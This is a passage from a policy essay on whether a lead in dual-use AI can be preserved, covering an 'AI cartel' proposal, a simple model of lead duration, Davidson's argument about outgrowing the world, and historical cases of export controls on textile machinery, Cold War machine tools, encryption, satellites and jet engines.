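Vaynman and Volpe think leading states and companies could keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, although they don't think states can limit AI itself. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "AI cartel" whose members would put digital watermarks in military AI systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and make their decisions easier to explain than those of civilian systems. Members would audit one another. Outsiders would have to follow the rules to obtain advanced military AI, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from its customers.

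The history of missiles gives this some support, since missiles became recognisable by where governments chose to put them. But those governments chose silos to protect their missiles from attack, which gave them a reason to keep using silos. A watermark offers no such protection, and a state that wanted to cheat could leave it off and call the system civilian. Inspectors would then have to examine civilian AI to find out.

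Companies would have to take part because they control the technology. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, note that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons, and draw on three earlier schemes:

- **Higher prices.** Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and some large retailers insist on it. Governments could likewise buy only AI that meets the cartel's standards.
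- **Fear of exclusion.** American chemical companies faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- **Help from governments.** In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, customs agencies provide enforcement that companies could not provide themselves.

The events of 2026 suggest that exclusion is the strongest of these motives. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business rather than drop its limits on the use of Claude, but it made several commitments to the government after an export order took its best models off the market.

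The chapter also argues that a cartel can hold only if nobody can keep a large advantage secret for long, the first country to build human-level AI cannot eliminate its rivals, and membership does not expose companies' valuable secrets. The last condition assumes that the members have solved the disclosure problem. An essay from the Lowy Institute disputes that the second condition would be met. It predicts that the winner would gain such a large advantage that each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other finish first. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believe this, a cartel has little chance, even if they are wrong.

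### Would a safety cartel also protect profits?

Although a rule about watermarks on weapons would hardly affect the price of a chatbot, a rule limiting who could buy chips or train large models would protect the companies that already have them. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some forms of AI governance could entrench the leading companies and make it harder for new ones to enter the market.

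In the earlier licensing example, two rival owners both sold licences and ended up poorer than if neither had. They would welcome a cartel agreement that forbade both to sell, even if they cared nothing about safety. But each would be tempted to break it, since a company earns most by selling while the other holds back, so governments would have to enforce it.

A cartel's rule may both improve safety and raise its members' profits, so their gain does not show that the safety reason is false. Their treatment of newcomers is better evidence, because a cartel protecting its prices would look for reasons to refuse even companies that met its safety standards.

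States outside the cartel would have reason to make their own chips, buy smuggled ones, or look for a supplier that had not joined. Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models, so a cartel without China could not keep capable AI from anyone. Including China would require the kind of cooperation between rivals that the superpowers managed over nuclear weapons.

Most states did not want a bomb, so the superpowers had only a few to coerce. An AI cartel would have many more, because nearly every state wants AI for its economy, and many would see exclusion as a threat to their prosperity even if they had no military ambitions. The cartel could offer them AI as a paid service, as the United States once offered reactor fuel. But the Europeans began enriching their own uranium because they did not want to depend on American fuel, and countries that rely on AI across their whole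 economies would have more to fear from a cutoff.

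## Does commercial value make a lead last or wear away?

Cartels, export bans and company secrecy can slow followers, but they can't speed up the leader. Sales can speed up the leader by bringing in money and experience, but they also give followers more to learn from. How long a lead in a dual-value technology lasts depends largely on which of these two effects of sales is stronger.

### What sales do for the leader and its followers

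Companies pay for research with revenue and with money from investors who expect future revenue. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, calls it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Investors would have been unlikely to spend this much on a technology that only militaries could buy.

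Investors fund followers as well as leaders, so their money lengthens a lead only if the leader gets more of it. The leader often does, because a known leader attracts investors and talented staff more easily. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay on whether one group could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) while AI advances gradually, lists this among the forces that lengthen leads, along with the data that a product's users generate.

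Scale also helps. If a model costs $10 billion to train, that is $100 per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $1,000 per customer for one with 10 million. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model.

Customers who have built their work around one supplier's product are slow to leave, which keeps revenue away from competitors that are behind. This effect is probably stronger for chips than for AI services, since a business can often switch models fairly easily. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) describes cheaper Chinese models as popular around the world, so customers have alternatives.

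Followers can distil an AI service or take apart a chip or a robot, and even an announcement can help them. In 2024 OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model did better when it spent more computing power on reasoning. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce.

Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Global trends of technological knowledge diffusion*, from the United Nations intellectual property agency (WIPO), explains that technology travels easily when built into goods, but unwritten expertise spreads mainly when people meet or move. A commercial industry gives skilled people more employers to move to than a secret weapons programme does.

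A large market attracts new competitors, but refusing to sell can too, as it did when Chinese companies on American restricted lists turned to domestic suppliers.

WIPO measures the speed of diffusion by how long it takes for a foreign patent to cite an invention. The average time fell from about 2.8 years in the early 1970s to less than two in 2020. It was 15 percent shorter than average in information and communication technology. A citation shows that people abroad know of an invention, though they may not be able to make it. The measure also leaves out anything firms keep secret.

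A leading country may also gain a good deal from an open exchange of ideas, since patent applicants in the United States cite foreign inventions sooner than foreign applicants cite American ones.

### A simple model of a lead

Let *g* be the lead in months. Each month it changes by

*p − k·g*

Here *p* is how fast the leader pulls ahead, in months of lead gained per month, and *k* is the share of the gap that followers close each month. The second term grows with the lead because a follower that is far behind has more to copy. The lead stops changing when the two terms are equal, so it settles at

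*g = p/k*

The figures below are invented for illustration. In each case the leader and its followers start level.

| Policy | p | k | Lead after one year | Lead after two years | Lead settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.2 months | 3.8 months | 10 months |
| Open sale | 0.3 | 0.06 | 2.6 months | 3.9 months | 5 months |
| Sale with guarded access | 0.3 | 0.03 | 3.1 months | 5.2 months | 10 months |

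Selling lengthens the eventual lead only if it raises *p* by a larger proportion than *k*. Open sale raises *p* by half compared with secrecy, but it triples *k*, so the lead settles at half its length under secrecy. Guarded access raises both by half, so the lead ends up as long as under secrecy, but it grows faster at first, and the company earns revenue throughout.

For the first two years, open sale gives a slightly longer lead than secrecy. The extra research money helps immediately, while copying does little harm until there is a sizeable gap to close. A company that needs to be ahead soon may therefore sell openly, even though secrecy would serve it better in the long run.

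A company with an established lead can also keep much of it for a while after it starts selling openly. If a company with a 10-month lead switches from secrecy to open sale, it still has a lead of 7.4 months a year later, so an outsider could easily conclude that selling had done little harm.

The case for secrecy depends on followers not responding to it. If a refusal to sell prompts them to put more into their own research and raises *k* from 0.02 to 0.04, secrecy gives the same 5-month lead as open sale.

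Urenco and the leading AI companies roughly follow the guarded-access approach, Urenco with enrichment and the AI companies with their best models. For AI, the weak point is distillation, which raises *k* even though the weights stay private.

The model treats *p* and *k* as fixed, but a lead in time can shrink because everyone speeds up. The essay on decisive strategic advantage makes this point to correct its author's earlier confusion of a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 120 ideas that a follower lacks, and the follower discovers 10 a month. The leader is a year ahead. If published research then lets everyone work ten times as fast, the follower needs only 1.2 months to find those 120 ideas, so the lead falls by nine-tenths even though the leader has leaked nothing.

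If each competitor instead relies only on its own discoveries, the lead in time stays the same while the lead in ideas grows. The essay compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart, where the distance between them grows as they accelerate but the time gap does not. A leader therefore benefits most from faster progress when it produces much of that progress itself and keeps the results secret. The essay's guess is that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a rapid advance lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

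### Railways, stealth aircraft and AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the AI Frontiers commentary against treating AI like nuclear technology, makes a historical case for expecting AI to spread quickly. He argues that a military technology spreads more slowly if the equipment is expensive and only armed forces want it. Stealth aircraft meet both conditions, and few countries have managed to copy them. Railways transformed warfare by moving armies quickly, but businesses also wanted them for shipping goods. That demand helped build dense networks around the world and made it hard for any country to keep an advantage in railways.

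Horowitz expected commercially driven AI to follow the railway pattern. Companies sell the technology abroad, and the prospect of profit encourages foreign companies to imitate it. Foreign governments can then draw on their own companies for military work. He thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might become leaders or at least fast followers, which would shrink the advantage of being first.

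He also described how a lead in military AI could last. Software that coordinates a whole battle may have no close civilian equivalent, and military systems need more protection against hacking and deception than civilian ones. If the most important military uses of AI depend on specialised research of this kind, they will be harder to copy. High computing costs could also limit advanced AI to the richest companies and countries.

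Computing costs have so far done much to slow the spread of AI. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent, according to Segal. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. Horowitz also expected trained algorithms to spread easily because they are software. Open-weight models do, but a company that sells only a model's answers can guard its weights much more closely than a railway builder could guard a locomotive.

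The historical contrast is less clear than these two examples suggest. Horowitz himself calls stealth an outlier. The Soviet Union soon built the bomb even though there was no commercial market for it. Jet engines still have very few makers, despite a huge market. Commercial demand seems to predict how many countries eventually get a technology better than it predicts how soon the closest rival gets it.

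Having a technology is also different from using it well. In the mid-nineteenth century, all European countries got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them effectively in war. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first used carrier planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into floating airfields.

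### A lead in adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's power depends more on using a new technology widely than on inventing it. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and work together with other inventions.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses Ding's main cases. Germany made celebrated advances in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools throughout its manufacturing. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, while American firms used computers in more parts of the economy.

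Adoption takes a long time because businesses have to reorganise. *Engines of Power* (2021), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, describes how factories got most of the benefit of electricity only after they gave each machine its own motor. They also needed people who understood the new equipment, which is why Ding emphasises training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

If Ding is right, a few months' lead in inventing AI models matters less than a lead in using them, which could last for decades. A country would then gain from selling AI widely at home even if this helped foreign developers catch up. Selling to a rival would be harder to justify, because it helps the rival adopt the technology, though the seller can't supply the skills and organisation the rival needs to use it well. Ding thinks American policymakers worry too much about leaks to China, and warns them against turning away Chinese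 students who add to American engineering talent.

Ding (2023) argued in his testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, that China was much better at innovation than at adoption. He divided the indicators in a 2020 global index into innovation and adoption, then averaged each country's rankings in each group. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for adoption, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States (lower is better).

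Some newer evidence is more favourable to China. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that in 2024 China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation and the United States had 393,700, though the United States was ahead in adopting cloud computing. The raw count favours a country with a huge manufacturing sector, but it is hard to reconcile with a general failure to adopt new technology. Campbell's *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (2026) describes China as betting on scale and real-world use, which is roughly the strategy Ding's theory recommends.

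Daniel Drezner objects that the theory offers governments little guidance because they can't be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. If adoption takes decades, a shift in power also begins long before anyone can see it. David Kang, another reviewer, thinks Japan was always too small to catch up with the United States, so its failure reveals little about China, which has four times the American population. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65 percent.

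Ding told the senators that his argument was mainly about economic competition and that being first might matter more for military power. But he and Dafoe expect the military effects of general-purpose technologies to be slow and broad too, and to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Horowitz also compares AI to electricity, but expects followers to catch up quickly if military AI relies on commercial technology. Both views could be right if AI models spread quickly while the industries and skills needed to exploit them do not. In that case, a large commercial market would shorten the leading country's lead in models but lengthen its lead in military strength.

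All this assumes that people have to adopt a technology for it to spread. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two more of the book's reviewers, ask whether AI might be different because it can replace workers and so speed up its own spread.

### Could a leader outgrow the world?

Davidson considers what would happen if AI and robots could do all the work people do. An economy could then use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly, and he calls his own conclusions tentative.

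He represents this kind of growth with a hyperbolic equation:

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t)*

*Y₀* is a country's initial output, *t* is time and *c* is a constant. The growth rate is *c* times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output becomes infinite when *t* reaches *1/(cY₀)*, so the equation can describe growth only until technology or resources run out.

Suppose one country produces 60 percent of world output, and *c* is set so that its output initially grows by 3.3 percent a year and the rest of the world's by 2.2 percent. The leader's share reaches 67 percent after 15 years, 86 percent after 27 and 94 percent after 29. If both instead grew exponentially at the same rate, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

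Davidson first considers the objection from trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so if a leader produces 25 percent of world output, roughly the United States' share, the others can form a bloc with the remaining 75 percent and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

Davidson thinks the United States could reach that threshold through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The American share, now 25 percent, can't itself rise eightfold, but it would reach about 73 percent if American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

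However, no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML's machines, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the company knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a leader could separate from other economies gradually, or accept a temporary loss. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the loss would not last long.

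He finds the objection that technology spreads much more convincing. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. A leader would have to prevent most of this copying to outgrow the rest of the world.

### Sales that firms would want to make

Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American company with very capable AI could earn a lot by helping a German manufacturer design and build better robots in its existing factories. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany and could help build the next generation of robots there.

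Suppose the United States produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40, and selling the technology abroad adds 10 units to American output and 30 to everyone else's. The United States is richer, with 70 units, but its share of world output has fallen from 60 percent to 50, and it can no longer outgrow the rest of the world. This is an example of a rivalrous externality, because an individual company has no reason to consider the country's lost share when deciding whether to sell.

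Davidson therefore thinks a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to block sales its own firms want to make. The government would have to accept lower national income, and American AI companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors. Many Americans would also object to cutting off friendly democracies. He says it could still happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to control the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend today's chip controls to try to outgrow authoritarian countries.

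Members of such an alliance might worry that it would split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the members together.

A single company would find it easier to avoid sales that helped its competitors, since it makes its own decisions. But it would need more than half of the world's physical capital as well as the best AI. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company started with $1 trillion of self-replicating machines and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. He thought this unlikely, though he later raised his estimate of the chances.

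### If AI does the research

One reply to Davidson is that leaks and copying happen at human speed. If AI made a leader's research a hundred times faster, foreign engineers might still need months to reverse-engineer a product, which would be obsolete by then. Automated research would also leave far fewer people with important secrets to sell or take to a competitor. In the lead equation, *p* would rise sharply while *k* stayed much the same, or even fell.

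This argument is strong if the leader alone has advanced AI. If followers have it too, they can use it to copy the leader's work, which should be easier than inventing because they can study a finished product. If *p* and *k* both rise tenfold, the lead in months stays the same. That lead may still matter more than before, since far more progress would happen each month.

Having fewer people who could leak a secret also does not stop others from discovering it. Pruet and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable AI could in principle rediscover secret algorithms or weapons physics. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a way to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and hid it for years, but outside researchers then discovered it independently.

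Davidson also suspects that selling and publishing spread more knowledge than spies do. A company that used its best AI only for its own products could refuse to help anyone copy them. But a company that sold AI to every industry would profit from selling to copiers as well as inventors, unless its government stopped it. Automated research might therefore protect a lead very well for an owner willing to give up most of the market, but much less well for one that kept selling its best AI.

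Even an enormous economic lead might not let a country dominate a nuclear-armed rival. The American economy is already many times the size of Russia's, but Russia can still deter an American attack. Davidson accepts that he overlooked this, though he expects a country so far ahead would eventually find a way to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Pruet and colleagues give an example of how that could begin, with AI speeding up the development of sensors that can find missile submarines.

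## What happened to earlier technologies with both markets and military uses?

Governments tried to restrict profitable technologies long before AI. Britain tried to keep its textile machines at home, the Western allies limited what the Soviet bloc could buy, and the United States has controlled exports of encryption, satellites and jet engines. In each case it helps to ask who wanted to withhold the technology, what they restricted, how long their lead lasted, and what ended or preserved it.

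### Britain's artisans and textile machines

In 1719 the British Parliament forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or other rival countries, and set a penalty for trying to entice them abroad. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, there were few reliable textbooks or journals, so the best way to steal an invention was to bribe a skilled workman. At first the government worried mainly about losing iron founders and watchmakers. After 1750 foreign spies turned to Britain's new textile machinery, and Parliament banned exports of the machines and tools as well.

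Spinning machines had little military value, so this case is better evidence about commercial incentives than military ones. In the rule for refusing a sale, the harm from a rival catching up economically (*E*) was large and the direct security harm (*H*) was small.

British cotton manufacturers did not want foreign competitors to have the machines, but the firms that made them wanted to sell them abroad. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many industrialists opposed the policy because it limited their market and would push other countries to develop their own machinery.

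The bans did not keep the technology in Britain for long. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a mill owned by Arkwright's former partner, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 similar machines were spinning cotton in Rhode Island, which put the United States about 19 years behind. Smugglers also took machines out of the country. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a commentary on the historian David Jeremy's research, describes them loading heavy machinery at major ports and says they could even buy insurance.

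In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) used Board of Trade records to show that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but kept restrictions on machinery exports until 1843, so for 19 years a mechanic could move to France and build a machine that his old employer might not be allowed to ship.

Britain remained the largest exporter of cotton cloth for about ninety years after its bans on exporting textile machinery ended, so its lead can't have depended on them. But selling the machines did help Japan, which overtook Britain in the 1930s, because many Japanese mills had started with equipment from British makers such as Platt Brothers of Oldham.

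### Computers and machine tools for the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War, a committee called CoCom coordinated Western limits on exports to communist countries. By the 1980s it included the United States, Japan and most of NATO. Governments wanted the limits for security, while companies generally wanted to sell. The United States usually wanted the strictest limits.

Computers were among the most important goods on the list. In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. It began producing its own versions in the early 1970s, when it was roughly eight years behind and IBM had already brought out a successor.

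The best-known breach of the rules concerned machine tools. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) recounts that the Soviet Union learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers from a spy ring led by John Walker, a navy communications specialist. But it could not use this knowledge, because making such propellers required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any it could build.

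The Soviet Union bought the machines instead. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* lists four machines from April 1981, which together cost $17.4 million. They were two storeys high and could control a cut along nine axes at once. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, made them and disguised them as simpler equipment to get them past export controls. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that ran them. A lawyer who investigated the sales for Toshiba Machine's parent company told The Christian Science Monitor that Toshiba Machine had made the sales knowingly, with approval from the top.

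This was a large rivalrous externality. Toshiba Machine earned $17.4 million, while the harm fell on the navies that had to find Soviet submarines. For comparison, a single American attack submarine cost several hundred million dollars. The amount of harm is uncertain. The Pentagon said the machines had helped Soviet submarines escape detection, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. But the Soviet navy had begun to receive noticeably quieter submarines in 1978, before the machines arrived, so the machines can explain only part of the improvement.

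The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian investigators suspected firms in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain of doing the same. Of the governments involved, only West Germany's had cooperated with the inquiry. The Soviet bloc also used front companies in neutral countries, including about a hundred in Austria alone, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. These companies bought components supposedly for Yugoslavia and sent them on to East Germany, Poland or the Soviet Union.

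Norway admitted its part early in 1987, and Japan followed by July after what the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, an insider's account, calls foot-dragging. An American government paper in the CIA archive argued against mandatory trade sanctions, on the grounds that the United States had made more progress by working with both governments to tighten their controls. Congress still banned the two companies from selling to the United States for three years.

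Sources disagree about whether the controls preserved the Western lead. The Insider says leaks and diversions had narrowed the gap significantly by the early 1980s, while Gilli and Gilli argue that the Soviet Union could not cope with American military technology from the late 1970s onwards. Both could be true, since a country may catch up on the goods it manages to buy while falling behind on what it has to develop itself.

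CoCom, which coordinated Western export controls against the Soviet bloc, closed in 1994. *Powering Proliferation*, a study by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues for the think tank CSIS, reports that Russia imported 80 to 90 percent of its machine tools between 2009 and 2019. If the controls had been the main obstacle for Russian toolmakers, fifteen years of much freer trade should have left them with a larger share of their home market. The planned economy and the collapse that followed it probably did more damage.

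### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government treated strong encryption much like a weapon. But banks and software companies wanted it for ordinary business.

The rules depended on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so the work of trying them all. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export ordinary software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A 56-bit key allows 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the same speed, finding a 40-bit key would take about three seconds. Foreign customers had little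 reason to buy software with such weak encryption.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had also tried to slow research. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) describes how an NSA employee warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography might break export law. The talk went ahead after the researchers consulted the university's lawyers. British intelligence had been hiding the same idea since 1970, and the secret lasted about six years, until the Stanford group published its own version in 1976.

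Once the ideas behind encryption were public, the software was easy to spread. A free encryption program called PGP spread around the world soon after its release in 1991. Export rules restricted the program's code on a disk but not in a printed book, so its supporters printed the code, carried the books to Europe and scanned the pages.

Foreign companies also sold encryption, and a count funded by the American industry found 805 foreign products from 35 countries as of June 1999. WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* says comparable products were readily available from countries with weaker controls. The share of the benefit that buyers could get elsewhere (*a*) was therefore close to 1, so refusing to sell prevented very little harm.

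The U.S. government relaxed its encryption export controls in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it eased the rules for banks first, then in 1998 for 56-bit products in general and for stronger products sold to insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. In January 2000 it removed most of the remaining restrictions. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption of any strength to non-government customers in nearly every country. Foreign governments could buy "retail" products too, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). Exporters usually had to submit a product for one technical review.

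*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the relaxation of export controls on cryptography as a victory for the computer industry after a long fight. Diffie and Landau were hardly neutral, since both worked for a computer company and Whitfield Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography. The government did not restore the old controls even after the attacks of 2001, as the title of their later paper, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, indicates.

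Although the export controls failed to keep knowledge of strong encryption at home, they probably delayed its use in everyday products, including those sold to Americans, because software companies prefer to sell one version of a product everywhere. The delay may have been useful, since an agency that wants to read messages benefits from a few years in which most people don't encrypt them.

### Commercial satellites

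In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. American companies helped investigate the failure, and Congress came to fear that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. In 1998 it passed a law that moved satellites from the Commerce Department, which had treated them as dual-use goods, to the State Department's arms-export rules, known as ITAR. The change took effect on 15 March 1999, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commercial Communications Satellites and Hot Section Technology*. Congress imposed these restrictions despite opposition from satellite makers.

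The American share of the market then fell, though estimates of the drop vary by source and by what was counted. Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*, counted contracts for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports a study of all commercial satellites. The Space Review, CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* and an opinion article in Breaking Defense give figures for longer periods.

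| Source | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|
| Mowry | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| Los Angeles Times | 75% (average for most of the 1990s) | 45% (2000) |
| The Space Review | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |
| CSIS | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Breaking Defense | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) |

All five show a large drop, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the rules caused it. Mowry notes that worldwide revenue from making satellites, $11.8 billion in 1998, was also falling. European manufacturers were improving, and TerraDaily names them alongside export controls as a major cause of the drop. A Satellite Today (2008) article adds that American companies had weakened their own supply chains by moving work abroad.

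Single-year figures can also shift easily because so few customers order satellites. TerraDaily reports that in 2000 Californian companies won 13 orders for geostationary satellites and European companies won 16. The Californian share of those 29 orders was 45 percent, but it would have been 52 percent if two of the European orders had gone to California.

The best evidence that the rules hurt American satellite makers comes from Chinese buyers. According to The Space Review, no Chinese operator bought a satellite covered by the American rules after 1999, and Chinese operators turned to European makers instead. A general slump or a better European product would not explain why only one country's buyers stopped completely. But China was only one part of the market, so the loss of Chinese orders can't account for a fall of 20 or 30 percentage points in American market share. The Space Review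 concludes that the rules were a significant cause but not the only one, which seems right.

American export rules aimed at China also helped to create competitors in Europe, much as American limits on enrichment contracts had done in the 1970s. European companies began to advertise satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no parts that required American permission. CSIS quotes an American study which found that the rules had encouraged "other nations, in many cases our allies, to develop indigenous space capabilities".

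The rules also did not stop China from learning to make communications satellites. In 2007 it launched one it had built for Nigeria. It might have done so sooner with American help, but nobody can say how much sooner.

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments concluded that most commercial satellites could safely come off the weapons list, and most did in 2014, though exports to China remained illegal. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, had predicted in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the market share American companies had given up was "permanently lost". American companies now build most of the world's satellites by number, but only because SpaceX makes thousands for its own Starlink network. That is a different business from the one they lost, and it grew more because of cheap rockets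 than because of the rule change.

### Jet engines

General Electric (GE) and Pratt & Whitney in the United States and Rolls-Royce in Britain have dominated the market for large airliner engines for decades. France's Safran joined them through a partnership with GE. These companies also make fighter engines. Airlines everywhere can buy the civilian engines, but the companies and their governments guard the knowledge of how to make them.

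The partnership between GE and Safran shows how commercial and security interests can be compatible. In the early 1970s, GE wanted to base an airliner engine on the core of an engine it had developed for an American bomber. The core is the hottest and most difficult part. The American government at first refused to license the project, but agreed in 1973 on condition that GE build the cores in the United States and ship them to France complete. The joint company, CFM, went on to sell tens of thousands of engines, so GE lost little business by guarding the core.

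### Why copying became harder

Many scholars of international relations believe that followers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy what the leader had to discover. Gilli and Gilli argue that this advantage has shrunk for advanced weapons. They say copying is cheaper and faster than inventing only if the follower can easily acquire the skills and facilities to use what it learns (its "absorptive capacity") and the leader's know-how spreads before the weapon is out of date. They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions.

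A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. With *n* parts, the number of pairs that could interfere with each other is

*n(n − 1)/2*

A machine with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. In most pairs, the two parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. In a modern jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter.

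Civilian industry used to supply much of the equipment and skill a country needed to copy foreign weapons. Rolls-Royce, a car company before the First World War, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting to make them. Gilli and Gilli think such a switch is now almost impossible because weapons require equipment and skills that no other industry uses. If they are right, a large commercial economy is much less help in copying weapons than the diffusion thesis assumes.

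Much of the know-how is also tacit, meaning that people acquire it through experience and can't fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli give an example from nuclear weapons. When the United States needed more of a warhead material codenamed Fogbank, it found that it had kept few records and that nearly everyone who knew how to make it had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. Spies can't steal records that were never made, and a defector from among the more than 6,000 engineers working on the F-35 fighter could pass on only a small part of what the group knows.

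### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain launched *Dreadnought*, which made existing battleships obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. Germany still matched the new ships within three to five years, helped by the steelmaker Krupp and a strong chemical industry. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

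China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, aiming to match the American F-22. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft. It also had Russian engines to study and far more money than Germany had. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and software.

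The comparison is imperfect because some of the difference in speed must come from the countries' starting points. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, while China in the 1990s was poor and still building aircraft from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts that the argument applies to very advanced systems that draw on many industries, but doubts that it applies to most of the military technology that spreads. A cheap drone, for example, has far fewer parts than a stealth fighter.

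### Separating know-how from the law

Western countries have also restricted exports of engine technology to China, so China's slow progress could be due to these restrictions as much as to the difficulty of acquiring tacit knowledge. Cases in which a government allowed the transfer help separate the two explanations.

In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the right to make its Spey fighter engine, along with the machinery to do it. Both sides expected production to start in about ten years, but Holderness and colleagues report that the line did not produce homegrown engines until 2013. Part of the delay arose because the aircraft that was to use the engine did not fly until 1988. Western countries also imposed an arms embargo in 1989, but Britain kept supplying Spey parts afterward, so the embargo did little to hold back this engine.

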